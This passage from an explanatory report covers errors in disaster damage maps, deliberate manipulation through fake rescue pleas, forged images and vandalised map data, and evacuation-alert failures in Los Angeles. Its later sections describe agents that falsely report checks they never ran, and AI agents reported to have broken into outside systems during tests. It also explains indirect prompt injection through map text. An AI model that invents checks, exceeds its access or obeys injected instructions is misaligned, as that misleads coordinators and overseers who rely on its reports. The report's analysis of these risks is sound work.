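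IMPACT Initiatives attributes nearly all of the overcount of destroyed buildings to Tacloban, which received far more news coverage than the other places. Volunteers who had seen the coverage may have expected destruction and tagged unclear buildings as destroyed. The report puts Tacloban's share of the overestimation at 92%, but gives figures of 56% to 76% for other municipalities. These can't all be shares of the same total, so Tacloban's contribution is unclear. There was no overestimation in Carles, which volunteers mapped only because the researchers asked them to. But those volunteers had also reviewed pre-storm images more thoroughly, which could explain the difference just as well.

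To find out why the tags were wrong, the researchers re-examined images of buildings that volunteers had tagged as undamaged but inspectors had found badly damaged. Most of the buildings appeared intact in the images, and only 20% of the reviewed tags contained a mistake that the image did not explain. The sample was very small, with ten buildings in the first round and 25 in the second, and included no buildings that volunteers had wrongly tagged as destroyed. The report suggests that those mistakes occurred because a habitable house with a badly damaged roof can look destroyed when each pixel is a metre across.

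The comparison had some weaknesses. Inspections began 20 days after the typhoon, when residents might already have repaired some of the damage. Repairs could make the volunteers appear to have overstated the damage, but can't explain the damage they missed. The students had training for the task but no engineering background. They used four damage grades, while the volunteers used three, so the researchers had to count partly damaged buildings as undamaged.

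HOT's community objected when the Red Cross circulated an interim version of the report. In an email that Sambale (2014) quotes in *Interim Report*, Pierre Béland argued that the report made the volunteers look responsible for the limits of the imagery. He wrote that the volunteers had aimed to find badly damaged zones, not to grade individual houses, and asked whether professionals would have done significantly better with the same images. The final report, published two months later, included the limits of the imagery in its summary and conclusion.

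The final report partly answers Béland's question. After the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, a network of scientists assessed damage from images and also reached an accuracy of 36%, missing 64% of the buildings that inspectors found damaged. This suggests that expertise alone doesn't solve the problem, although the disaster and the method were different. His point about zones is fair too, because a map can be wrong about many houses and still identify the worst district. But if the volunteers overstated destruction mainly in Tacloban, a comparison between zones would also have been wrong, favouring the city that already had the most attention.

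### What sharper images reveal

If the imagery caused many of the errors after Haiyan, sharper images should show more damage. Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Now you see it, Now you don't*, using 15,814 buildings that both drones and satellites had photographed after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. Each pixel covered 2 to 5 centimetres of ground in the drone images and 30 to 80 centimetres in the satellite images. Human annotators graded both sets on xBD's scale, so different scales can't explain the differences in the damage grades. Those who graded the satellite images never saw the drone images.

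The drone and satellite labels disagreed for at least 29.02% of the buildings. Many buildings appeared in several satellite images, and this figure counts a building as a match if any of its satellite labels agreed with the drone label. When the researchers used only the satellite image closest in date to the drone image, the disagreement rose to 32%. Two satellite labels for the same building disagreed in only 7.4% of pairs, so careless labelling probably explains little of the gap. However, the reviewers saw all the satellite images of a building together, which may have made those labels more consistent.

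The satellite labels showed at least 20.43% less damage than the drone images, and the difference was in the middle grades. Of the buildings with minor damage in the drone images, more were labeled "no damage" than "minor damage" in the satellite images. For destroyed buildings, the two counts differed by less than 5%, which could be due to chance. After a hurricane, a satellite map may give a fairly accurate count of destroyed buildings but miss much of the partial damage. The audit covered no earthquakes, and about 90% of its buildings came from Hurricane Ian.

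The drone labels may also be wrong, because nobody inspected these buildings on the ground. Drones, too, usually view buildings from above. Errors in labelling drone images contributed to the demolition of repairable houses after Hurricane Laura.

These findings matter for image models because a model learns to reproduce the labels in its training set. HOT's damage model in fAIr was trained on xBD, where annotators had graded buildings from satellite images. If they labelled a house as undamaged because its roof looked whole, the model learned to do the same. More training on these labels makes the model better at matching the annotators, but doesn't teach it to find damage they couldn't see. The usual tests don't reveal the problem, because their labels come from the same kind of image. Manzini and colleagues warn that a model could match every label in its test set and still disagree with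 another source on as many as 29% of buildings.

Training a satellite model on drone labels would not solve this, because the model would learn to mark damage that its own images don't show and would probably overstate damage elsewhere. The audit recommends that models output the range of labels that other views might support, instead of a single grade. An agent that reduces this range to "damaged" or "intact" would discard that information.

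### Conflicting results in Venezuela

The same difficulties arose after the June 2026 earthquakes. HOTOSM's *2026 Venezuela earthquake* gives fAIr's results for six areas. The table shows the 2 July version.

| Area | Buildings | Minor | Major | Destroyed | Share graded as damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caracas | 157,252 | 12,074 | 1,507 | 246 | 8.8% |
| La Guaira | 18,430 | 2,680 | 424 | 140 | 17.6% |
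| Catia La Mar | 24,495 | 2,212 | 566 | 285 | 12.5% |
| Caraballeda | 5,366 | 311 | 64 | 59 | 8.1% |
| Naiguatá | 2,438 | 413 | 90 | 16 | 21.3% |
| Morón | 12,369 | 719 | 188 | 75 | 7.9% |

In Caracas, fAIr graded 13,827 buildings as damaged. A separate radar product, which US researchers made with data from the European satellite Sentinel-1, covered the city and detected no damage. HOT warned that most of the damage in Caracas was inside buildings or in soft storeys, which satellite images taken from directly overhead don't show. HOT described its own map of the city as an aid for choosing what people should look at more closely.

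fAIr's damage model compares ordinary images from before and after the earthquakes, while the radar product detects abrupt changes in the signal that returns from the ground. Each Sentinel-1 measurement covers a patch roughly 5 by 20 metres. A collapsed block can change the signal strongly, but a cracked column may not affect it. "None detected" therefore means only that the radar product found no change large enough to count as damage.

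Inspectors did find serious damage in the city. *Más de 22.200 edificaciones inspeccionadas blindan la seguridad estructural de Caracas* (Padilla, 2026) reports that they had checked 22,241 buildings by 6 August and red-tagged 12%, or about 2,670. The radar result therefore didn't prove that Caracas was safe. But the inspections don't show that fAIr was right either, because the city's totals don't indicate whether the red-tagged buildings were among those fAIr had marked. Inspectors may also have started with the buildings that worried people most, so the 12% can't be taken as the rate for the whole city.

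Using the same radar method on data gathered on 25 June, the researchers estimated that about 58,870 buildings were likely damaged or destroyed nationwide. According to the Free Press Journal, the official count at the time was 855, and the researchers cautioned that nobody had verified their estimate on the ground. CiudadCCS's *Comisión evaluadora ha revisado más de 58 mil estructuras tras sismos* reports that inspectors had made 58,219 inspections by mid-August. An agent looking for confirmation could easily take this number as support for the radar estimate, but it counts buildings that inspectors visited, and 59% of those received a green tag.

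A coordinator might try to settle such conflicts by counting how many sources mark a building, and HOT treats agreement between its sources as a sign of higher confidence. This works best when the sources make different mistakes. fAIr and Microsoft's model both use images from above, so in coastal towns where both were available, both could show a building as intact when its ground floor had failed. This is a shared error, a mistake that several sources make because they rely on the same image, data or model. The radar product might have offered a more independent view, but HOT left it out of the combined map because volunteers can't easily confirm radar changes by eye, according to HOTOSM's *Validated damage areas*.

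First estimates can also change a great deal with better evidence. On 29 June, UNDP estimated from satellite images, AI and engineering assumptions that the earthquakes had left 1.2 million tonnes of debris. UNDP's *The power of data* reports that sharper images and field checks had raised the figure by 75%, to 2.1 million tonnes, by mid-July. The published account does not separate the effect of hidden damage from that of the original assumptions.

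### Places that nobody has assessed

On many damage maps, a town with no marked buildings may be undamaged or may not have been assessed. The Haiyan volunteers' data had this problem because the study counted a building's default tag, which said only that it was a building, as "undamaged". HOT had told volunteers to leave that tag unchanged if the image was unclear, so the undamaged count included some buildings they could not judge.

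An agent can make the same mistake with a simple count. If it searches a town for buildings labelled "damaged" and no buildings there have been labelled, the result is zero. That count is correct, but the coordinator may take it to mean that no buildings were damaged. The "unknown" label that Microsoft's HASTE gave to buildings under cloud in La Guaira helps to prevent this, provided the agent includes it in the answer.

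*Mapping to support the Venezuela earthquake response*, a discussion on OpenStreetMap's community forum, describes an independent volunteer's attempt to list the places that no damage map covered after the earthquakes. The volunteer used automated tools to compare the locations of towns and villages with Microsoft's damage map, the Copernicus maps and the area of a HOT mapping task. Of 109 places on the La Guaira coast, 42 lay outside all three. The full list had 46 places, including four on the coast to the west. One of those four was Tucacas, where the press had reported the collapse of a five-storey building.

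The volunteer later checked the list against 25 newly released satellite scenes. The scenes covered 29 of the 46 places, so analysts could start to assess those places. The other 17, including Tucacas, were still not covered.

The list was a rough guide. It represented each town by a single point, so a town could count as covered even if the map missed half of it. It also counted the HOT task area as covered, although volunteers were still mapping there and might not have assessed any damage. The list may have overstated the gap elsewhere, because it left out some products. Naiguatá was on the list, but HOT's fAIr dataset covers it and grades 21.3% of its buildings as damaged, the highest share of the six areas. Nobody had validated that result by 2 July, but it shows that a blank space on a map could be misleading. The volunteer also pointed out that a place without a damage map might still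 be getting help, as Tucacas was from international rescue teams.

An area can have a recent image but lack other data the analysis needs. UN-SPIDER reports that images from before the earthquakes were scarce for parts of the affected area, which makes it harder to tell new damage from old. HOT found that OpenStreetMap also had very few building outlines in the affected towns, and more than 400 contributors worked to add them. If an agent calculates damage for each stored outline, a building without one will be left out of the results entirely, without even being marked as unknown.

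### When most buildings are intact

When damage is rare, even a model that reads images well can produce a map on which most of the buildings marked as damaged are sound. The following example uses HOT's number of buildings in Caracas, and the other figures are illustrative. Suppose 1% of the 157,252 buildings are damaged, and an image model finds 90% of them but also wrongly marks 2% of the sound ones.

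| | Damaged | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as damaged | 1,415 | 3,114 | 4,529 |
| Not marked | 158 | 152,565 | 152,723 |
| Total | 1,573 | 155,679 | 157,252 |

Only 1,415 of the 4,529 marked buildings are damaged, a precision of about 31%. The model seldom marks a sound building as damaged, but the city has 99 sound buildings for every damaged one, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. The map labels almost 98% of all buildings correctly, but a team that visits the marked ones will find more than two-thirds of them undamaged.

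In general, if p is the share of buildings that are damaged, r the recall and f the share of sound buildings that the model wrongly marks, then

precision = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

In a district where 20% of the buildings are damaged, the same model's precision rises to about 92%. A coordinator can therefore learn little about a particular street from a single accuracy figure for the whole city. Testing the model in the worst-hit district would make it look much more reliable than it is elsewhere.

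The true share of damaged buildings in Caracas is unknown. Assuming the red tags and HOT's building count cover roughly the same area, the red tags alone equal about 1.7% of that count, and many partly damaged buildings may have received yellow tags. A recall of 90% is probably too high for a city where damage is scattered. If most damaged buildings have intact neighbours, a model may miss a third to a half of them, as Guo and colleagues found. If it missed half in this example, precision would fall to about 20%, and the map would leave out 786 damaged buildings instead of 158.

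## False data and deliberate manipulation

Manipulation is deliberate, unlike the overcounting of destroyed buildings by well-meaning volunteers after Typhoon Haiyan or the intact roofs that hid cracked columns in Caracas. A person may invent a plea for rescue, alter a photograph or delete a road from a public map database. People who do this do not always intend to hurt the response. Police in Japan and Nepal have arrested people over false disaster posts, and the suspects mostly seem to have wanted attention or amusement.

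Someone who deliberately falsifies a map can put the error where it does most harm, for example on the only bridge into a town, whereas honest errors fall wherever the image or the software fails. This makes random sampling a weaker check. Suppose a map grades 10,000 buildings and an analyst inspects 100 of them at random. If an image model got 500 wrong, the sample will contain about five of the errors. If somebody has falsified only the 20 buildings around a hospital, the sample will miss all 20 about four times in five. Random checks are still useful because a manipulator can't know in advance which buildings the analyst will pick, but the analyst also has to look directly at the few places where one wrong label would change the decision.

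A manipulator can also make false data agree with the sources that a checker is likely to consult. Agreement with a second source is therefore weaker evidence when manipulation is possible than when the only risk is an accidental shared error, such as one that arises because two maps rely on the same image.

### False calls for help

The best-documented cases come from Japan. On the evening of 1 January 2024, after an earthquake on the Noto Peninsula, someone claimed on X that their family was trapped under a collapsed building. Police in Ishikawa Prefecture sent a rescue crew, which found no such emergency, according to *Disaster and Disinformation*, a review of a book by the journalist Hori Jun. Nearly seven months later, police arrested a 25-year-old company employee living in another prefecture. The Japan Times (2024) reported that he admitted to the posts and said he had wanted a lot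 of responses.

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Survey Results on Digital Utilization Trends in the 2024 Noto Peninsula Earthquake* (2025) reports, based on interviews, that false posts led authorities in some of the worst-hit areas to send out rescue teams, which found nobody in need. Software from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) picked out 1,091 rescue requests from the first 24 hours. Researchers compared them with information about the actual damage and judged 104, about 10%, to be false. After the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake, the figure was one in 573. *False Information Common in X Posts About Noto Peninsula Earthquake*, which gives both counts, quotes an NICT representative who blames a rise in copied and false posts made to gain views. Many of the Noto requests repeated the same text from several accounts, so there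 were probably far fewer than 104 invented emergencies. About nine in ten requests were not found to be false, so a rescue service that ignored all of them would have abandoned people who needed help.

Some of these posts were easy to catch, including a few that named districts that don't exist in the affected area. After another strong earthquake in Kumamoto in July 2026, a plea from someone who claimed to be buried alive drew more than 300,000 views, but the address it gave did not exist, as Seol (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24, citing the broadcaster NHK. An agent could check every address against a map in seconds, but it would miss false pleas that use a real street and might reject a real one from a trapped person who mistyped the address.

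False pleas could enter a map wherever software turns posts into data. A Japanese system of this kind was on public trial from 2016 until early 2024. It extracted reports such as "fires are occurring" from a tenth of all Japanese posts on X and sorted them by municipality. If another post contradicted a report, the system flagged the report as possibly false, according to a document by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The Noto posts suggest a weakness in this check, since copies of a false plea don't contradict one another and an invented district has no residents to contradict them. Any claim that a false plea reached responders this way would be conjecture.

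### Generated and relabelled photographs

On the night of 3 December 2025, a small earthquake of magnitude 3.3 shook Lancashire in north-west England. A picture then spread online that appeared to show major damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half, and 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that 32 services were delayed. Inspectors found the bridge intact, and the line reopened at around 2 a.m., according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025).

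The rail minister, Lord Hendy, later told Parliament that Network Rail had treated the picture like an unconfirmed call from a member of the public (Parallel Parliament, *Railways*, 2025). He said staff stop the trains and go to look while others check the report against information from drivers, cameras and sensors on the structure. Hendy called the image AI-generated, but the law firm CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) noted on 17 December that nobody had verified the picture's origin or opened a formal investigation.

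Network Rail's decision was sound even though the picture was false, because a needless 90-minute stop was better than risking lives by letting a train onto a broken bridge. The picture also prompted an inspection, which showed that it was fake. A forged picture that showed a damaged bridge as intact would be more dangerous, since it would give nobody a reason to inspect. In Manila, several fire engines rushed to a burning truck, and the crews discovered on arrival that it existed only in a viral image, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *AI-generated truck fire photo causes panic, prompts emergency response in Manila*.

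Refuting a fake takes much longer when nobody can easily visit the place or publish a correction. Half an hour after the first Kumamoto earthquake in 2016, a man posted a photograph of a lion on a street and claimed it had escaped from the city's zoo. Users shared it more than 20,000 times within an hour. The earthquake had knocked the zoo's website offline, so the zoo could not post a denial there, and the story subsided only when a local newspaper refuted it two days later.

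The 2026 floods in Nepal brought fakes on a larger scale. On 26 August, part of a glacier collapsed on the border with Tibet and sent water, rock and mud down the Bhotekoshi valley. The disaster killed more than 1,400 people and left over 5,650 missing, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *How China and Nepal are battling flood rumours online* (2026). The Kathmandu Post's *In disaster aftermath, Nepal battles a flood of misinformation* (2026) describes how false clips appeared within hours, while families were looking for relatives and officials were still trying to establish the extent of the damage. Some clips were AI-generated, while others were real footage with a false label, such as a glacier collapse filmed in Alaska a few days earlier.

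In *AI content masquerades as Nepal flood disaster coverage*, Atkinson examined one of these clips, a video of a wave hitting a village street in which a man briefly splits in two and ruined houses turn into boulders. Google's software found SynthID in it, an invisible watermark that some image generators add. For a clip of a jet bombing a dam, a reverse image search was enough, because it showed that the video had been online since at least 10 May, months before the flood. Atkinson published these findings on 2 September, a week after the flood. A watermark is good evidence that an image is artificial, but its absence proves little, because not every generator adds one and relabelled footage never had one.

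One of the Nepal fakes, a pair of pictures of a town before and after the flood, looked much like the material that damage analysts use. It was made with an OpenAI image generator, and dozens of accounts republished it, according to AAP's *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*. The post did not name the town, so a person or an agent would have had to guess the location before putting it on a map.

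Officials acted more slowly than the posts spread. Baral (2026), in *Government asks Meta, TikTok to remove graphic flood content, misinformation*, reports that Meta and TikTok took 24 to 48 hours to act on a complaint. Nepal's press regulator opened a complaints portal, and by 1 September the authorities had told 72 users to take material down, according to Telangana Today's *Nepal battles misinformation as AI-generated visuals flood social media after disaster* (2026). AFP found that Nepal and China had also targeted some posts with genuine footage, which a mapper might have used to confirm damage.

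Checking that a picture comes from an official account helps, but it doesn't prove the picture is genuine. During floods in Thailand in late 2025, a border police unit published an AI-altered photograph of its own relief work. The original showed unarmed officers in orange life vests, and the altered version gave them helmets and body armour. Khaleej Times reported that, according to an officer, the unit had wanted to show its readiness.

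### Forged satellite images

The clearest example of a forged satellite image comes from the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. The Tehran Times, an English-language daily aligned with the Iranian state, posted a pair of images that it said showed a destroyed American radar in Qatar. Dawn's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US Iran war disinformation* reports researchers' finding that someone had used AI to alter a Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain.

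DW found that the "before" picture matched a real Google Earth capture from 10 February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles. The "after" picture, in which buildings had changed shape, was false, and so was the stated location. But Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and authentic satellite images showed damage there. A checker who compared the "before" picture with Google Earth would therefore have found a match, and one who looked for news of an attack on that base would have found it.

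To expose such a forgery, a checker needs a real image of the same place taken after the event. These images became harder to get during the war. Planet Labs, a large satellite operator, extended its delay on releasing sharp images of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. After natural disasters, operators often make images easier to get. In *OSINT Field Notes #12*, Strick (2026), an investigator who works with public sources, describes how the operator Vantor opened its images of the Nepal floods to everyone. Strick advises people to note each scene's identifier and capture time and to check its outline, cloud cover and viewing angle before studying the picture. This takes about a minute and also catches honest mistakes, because an image may be published long after it was captured.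 The Nepal collection, for example, included older scenes.

An analyst or agent that fetches scenes directly from the satellite operator's catalogue is hard to fool with a fake picture from social media. The risk is greater if the agent searches the open web for images, or if someone uploads a file with no identifier. No forged satellite image is known to have altered a disaster map so far.

Software that detects forgeries exists mainly in the laboratory. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) trained image models on about 134,000 real and generated satellite images. Convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small patches, were good at finding local flaws. Vision transformers, which compare distant parts of an image directly, were better at detecting terrain that changed unnaturally from one area to the next. But someone faking damage might alter a few roofs in an otherwise genuine scene.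 Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, point out that existing test sets either contain wholly generated images or don't record which pixels were altered. Their own prototype has 30 carefully altered images and 30 authentic ones, too few for an operations centre to estimate how many forgeries a detector would miss.

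### Vandalised map data and hidden instructions

Anyone with an account can edit OpenStreetMap, which let volunteers fill in missing buildings in Venezuela but also allows vandals to make false edits. In August 2018, Snapchat and other apps labeled New York City with an antisemitic name that came from a vandal's edit to OpenStreetMap. Mapbox, which supplied the maps, said its software had flagged the edit but a human reviewer had let it through by mistake.

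A false or missing road is harder to notice than an offensive city name, and it could change which hospitals an agent reports as reachable. In a disaster, hundreds of honest newcomers may be editing the same towns, which would make one harmful change harder to spot. Experienced mappers would also be watching those towns more closely than usual, and OpenStreetMap keeps a history that lets them undo an edit, but an agent may still be working from a copy made before the correction. Any claim that deliberate vandalism has misled a disaster response is conjecture.

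Unlike older mapping software, an agent can mistake data for instructions, because its language model receives both as text. If a web page, field report or map layer description contains a sentence worded as a command, the agent may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection and have demonstrated it repeatedly in tests with agents that read web pages and e-mail. Its use against disaster maps is also conjecture. Systems like GeoFaham, which store the geometry separately, reduce the amount of outside text that reaches the model, but the model still has to receive names and descriptions. The possible harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that can only draft maps could produce a bad draft, while one that can also send alerts could spread the error before anyone sees it.

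### Agents that misreport their own work

An agent can give a false account of its work even when nobody has tampered with the data. Suppose its final message says that it compared the damage map with a second satellite image, but its log contains no tool call that opened one. Even if the map is right, the statement is false, and a coordinator may rely on it when deciding that no person needs to check the map. This can happen without any plan to deceive. Finished analyses usually mention such a comparison, and a language model may write the sentence because it fits that pattern.

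Disaster benchmarks reveal little about how often agents invent checks. DORA and GISAgentBench mainly grade the result, so an invented check would probably not lower a score if the answer was correct. In some of GISAgentBench's failed runs, the agent never saved its file. If it then claimed to have finished the map, a user would have noticed the problem when they tried to open the file, but they could not detect an invented comparison this way.

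Planetizen's *When AI goes rogue* recounts 2026 figures on agents acting outside their instructions. In 141,006 cybersecurity test runs, Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. An outside firm had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, although Claude had been told it was offline. These figures measure unauthorised access, not false reporting, and a mapping agent has different tools and tasks, so the rate cannot be applied to it.

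The same column also covers OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. The people who run an agent may therefore not know what it has done, and its final message is not a reliable way to find out. They need a provenance record that separate software writes and the agent cannot edit.

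### Honest error is still the larger problem

An emergency office with two analysts and one night to work could reasonably object that guarding against manipulation distracts from ordinary errors. The best agent on DORA failed nearly half of its tasks without any sabotage, and volunteers after Typhoon Haiyan disagreed with inspectors about most buildings. No documented manipulation of a disaster map has caused errors on that scale.

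A comparable delay occurred in Nepal, though it did not involve maps. On 28 August 2026, two days after the flood, Nepal's police posted that they had received information that a dam on the Tibetan side had burst again. *Nepal braces for second flood wave as death toll keeps rising* (Pradhan, 2026) reports that the government then said it had no information about any burst, and that Chinese officials described a lake that was overflowing but stable. Amid the warnings, Nepal halted its rescue work for 90 minutes, according to AsiaOne's *Lake formed by landslide on Nepal-Tibet border overflows, halting rescue work* (2026). The river was rising, so the halt was probably wise, but confusion among honest officials delayed the search for hundreds of missing people for about as long as the fake picture in Lancaster delayed trains.

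The objection is right that most of the effort should go into checking for honest error. Many of those checks, such as confirming the capture date or looking up an address, also catch crude fakes with no extra work. But the objection is a weaker argument for ignoring manipulation altogether. An office that had planned from the 2016 Kumamoto figures would have expected one false plea in 573, but the rate after Noto eight years later was more than 50 times higher. Studying honest errors also doesn't show how far to trust a random sample or a second source that agrees, the two checks that a manipulator can defeat most easily. For the few bridges, hospitals and shelters on which a decision depends, a phone call to someone who can see the place checks for both honest error and manipulation.

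## How map errors affect evacuation decisions

A wrong map can lead officials to evacuate people who are safe or fail to evacuate people who are in danger. Los Angeles County had both kinds of mistake in January 2025. In the early hours of 8 January, evacuation orders for west Altadena went out long after the first signs that a fire was heading there. On the afternoon of 9 January, a warning meant for one small area reached phones across the county of 10 million people. No AI agent caused either event, but officials would use an agent's map to make the same kinds of decisions.

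### From a hazard map to an order

An evacuation decision begins with an estimate of where the hazard is or will be. This may be a forecast or a perimeter, which is the outline of the area already burning or flooded. Officials usually order evacuations by zone rather than along that outline. They divide the county in advance into named zones, often bounded by major streets, so that a commander can name a zone over the radio. Los Angeles County (2025) explained in a letter to Congress that before it had such zones, staff had to draw each area by hand and move files between systems, which was slow and prone to error.

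A trigger, such as a report that the fire has crossed a certain ridge, then prompts the decision. In Los Angeles, the field commander chooses the zones, and a county representative at the command post passes their names to the emergency operations centre. Staff there send the alert through IPAWS, the federal channel that delivers messages to every phone in a chosen area. Unlike a warning, an evacuation order is mandatory. People who leave under either one also need a route.

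| Step | How a spatial error can enter | How late someone can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast or perimeter | The outline is hours old or leaves out small fires ahead of the main one | Until a commander relies on it |
| Zones | A boundary street separates two areas with nearly the same risk | Until the commander names the zones |
| Trigger | Nobody can see the place where the trigger would occur | Until the fire arrives, with less time to escape |
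| Approval | An official takes "outside the perimeter" to mean "safe" | Until staff send the alert |
| Alert | The software loses the target area | Within minutes, and only for phones it has not yet reached |
| Route | A fallen tree blocks a road that is open on the map | Until drivers reach the blockage |

Matching a fire's perimeter to zones also discards the fire's distance from each zone. A fire 200 metres from a zone and one five kilometres away may both give the result "outside".

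Correcting an alert may take only a radio call before staff send it. After that, cancelling it can stop it from reaching more phones, but people who have already read it need a second message. Officials can still issue an order they wrongly held back, but residents will have lost hours they could have used to leave.

### When an evacuation is worth ordering

An official who waits until a fire is certain to reach a zone will usually order the evacuation too late. A simple rule shows how much certainty is enough. Suppose an evacuation costs C, whether or not the hazard arrives, and a timely one avoids a loss L if it does. If the probability of the hazard is p, ordering costs C and not ordering leads to an average loss of p × L. The official should therefore order the evacuation when

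p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L.

If the loss is 50 times the cost of evacuating, C/L is 1/50 and the threshold is 2%. A 5% risk in a zone is well above that. Staying put would cost 0.05 × 50C = 2.5C on average, while leaving costs C.

Suppose an agent estimates the probability that a fire will reach each patch of ground. To make a readable map, it draws a line around the patches that the fire is more than 50% likely to reach. An area with a 5% risk falls outside that line, so the agent lists it as "outside the zone". An official who reads this as no risk will not order an evacuation. The agent's estimate and geometry were correct, but it drew the line at 50% when the evacuation decision needed a line at 2%.

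Suppose a fire has a 5% chance of reaching a zone, evacuating the zone costs C, and failing to evacuate it before the fire arrives costs 50C. Over 100 such cases, the fire would reach the zone about five times. Never evacuating would cost about 5 × 50C = 250C, while evacuating every time would cost 100C, even though about 95 of the evacuations would turn out to be needless. A high share of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that officials order evacuations too readily. An agent can help by reporting the probability for each zone, or by drawing the evacuation boundary at the probability threshold that officials have chosen.

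The rule is harder to apply in a real fire. C includes more than money, because moving frail people at night can injure them, and the ratio differs between a street of houses and a nursing home. Waiting for a better estimate also shortens the time people have to leave. Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026) describes this as a tension over how much action to take and when. Early in the night of the Eaton fire, commanders and some nearby cities discussed at length how many people to displace.

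A reliable probability may also be unavailable. According to Citygate Associates, the models that California's fire agencies use predict how fire spreads through vegetation but not among buildings, and they need regular observations to stay accurate. An agent running such a model could still produce a precise figure for a street of houses, but an official should not treat it as a measured risk.

### A county-wide alert for a local fire

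The Kenneth Fire broke out on 9 January 2025, two days into the Los Angeles fires. At 3:56 p.m., a county warning meant for a small part of the San Fernando Valley went to nearly 10 million people. LAist reports that phones sounded as far away as Long Beach and Catalina Island.

The county had chosen the right area, but according to the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025), its outline never reached the federal alert channel. The software did not warn the operator that the outline was missing and that the alert would go to the whole county. Genasys, which supplied the software, believed a network disruption was the cause. It traced the problem to one version of its user interface but could not reproduce the error, so a network disruption is only the probable cause.

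County staff cancelled the alert after 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction 20 minutes later. The response was quick, as the congressional review says, but by then phones across the county had already sounded. The review also found the alert's original wording vague. People far from the fire could not easily tell that it wasn't meant for them.

Over the following days, some phones kept receiving alerts that were no longer active. ABC News obtained a message asking for help because nothing had worked. Its writer had no active alerts left, "in an effort to control this error". The county initially believed that phone equipment was sending stored messages as its power came back. The congressional review attributed the duplicate and delayed alerts to network overload, messages without unique identifiers and long alert durations, and rejected downed cell towers as the cause. Under either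 explanation, the county could cancel an alert in its own system but could not stop every copy.

The county switched to the state's alert system on 10 January and returned to Genasys on 30 January, after the company added safeguards. The software now warns users if an alert is about to go county-wide. The county also added the date and time to its message templates. Federal regulators had already given mobile providers until December 2026 to include maps in alerts showing the recipient's location relative to the emergency.

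The main lesson for maps made by agents is that checking the map would not have caught this error. The official who approved the area and the operator who selected it had both done their jobs, and the error occurred afterwards. To catch it, someone would have had to compare the area the federal channel received with the area the commander had approved. A simpler safeguard would be for the software to reject any alert that arrives without an outline.

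Missing data can lead to warning too many people or too few. Here, the system treated a missing outline as the whole county. An agent that treats a failed search for threatened homes as proof that there are none would warn nobody. The new on-screen warning is also meant for a person sending the alert. If an agent sent the alert, the warning would go to the agent, which might continue anyway.

### The late orders for west Altadena

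The Eaton Fire started at about 6:15 p.m. on 7 January 2025, in a canyon above Altadena. It killed 19 people, all but one of them in west Altadena, according to the Los Angeles Times. Evacuation planners had used Lake Avenue, which runs north to south, as a boundary between zones, and the first orders covered only zones east of it.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:45 p.m. | High winds have grounded all aircraft |
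| 7:26 p.m. | First evacuation orders, including five Altadena zones east of Lake Avenue |
| 9:00 p.m. | Further orders for zones immediately east of Lake Avenue |
| 9:30 p.m. | Fire is spreading west of its origin, according to a later state-commissioned timeline |
| 12:55 a.m. | First confirmed building fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 2:18 a.m. | Commanders hear on the radio that the fire is moving west |
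| About 3:00 a.m. | The county's representative passes the new zones to the operations centre |
| 3:25 a.m. | Orders go out for 12 Altadena zones west of Lake Avenue and for a nearby NASA laboratory |
| 5:13 a.m. | The main fire front is one block west of Lake Avenue |

The evacuation orders came almost six hours after the first signs that the fire was spreading west. Residents west of Lake Avenue received no evacuation warning before the orders, according to the Fire Safety Research Institute's *New Report Shows Fire Shifted Toward West Altadena Hours Before Official Accounts* (2025).

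Most of the delay came before the commanders recognised the danger. With no aircraft flying, they could not see the fire on the slopes above the town. At 12:56 a.m., the chief of operations was about a mile east of Lake Avenue, in smoke that cut visibility to perhaps 50 to 75 yards. The fire front was on a ridge 1,200 feet above. Commanders had also heard repeated reports that the fire was pushing east, and a 1993 fire in the same hills had mainly moved east.

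Satellite maps could have helped. FireGuard, a National Guard programme, maps a fire's heat from satellite images every 15 to 45 minutes. Its maps for that evening show the fire moving west across the mountainside between 9:08 and 9:52 p.m. The commanders did not have these maps, which investigators later used to reconstruct the night.

The orders went out 67 minutes after the commanders recognised the danger. Choosing the zones and passing them on took about 42 minutes, and preparing and sending the alert took 25. An agent that quickly listed the zones in the fire's path might have shortened the first step. It could not have shortened the second unless the county had also let it prepare the alert, which would bring its own risks.

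Citygate Associates concluded that the commanders had not failed. They ordered the evacuation when they learned of the danger, and the main fire front did not cross Lake Avenue until after 5 a.m. But the front is a poor guide to when residents were in danger, because wind can carry embers far ahead of it and start new fires. Falling power lines may also have started fires that night. A house west of Lake Avenue was burning two and a half hours before the orders.

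An agent could make the same mistake even with perfect satellite data. If a commander had asked it at 3 a.m. whether the fire front had crossed Lake Avenue, the correct answer would have been no. It would have been better to ask which zones the fire or its embers might reach before people could get out.

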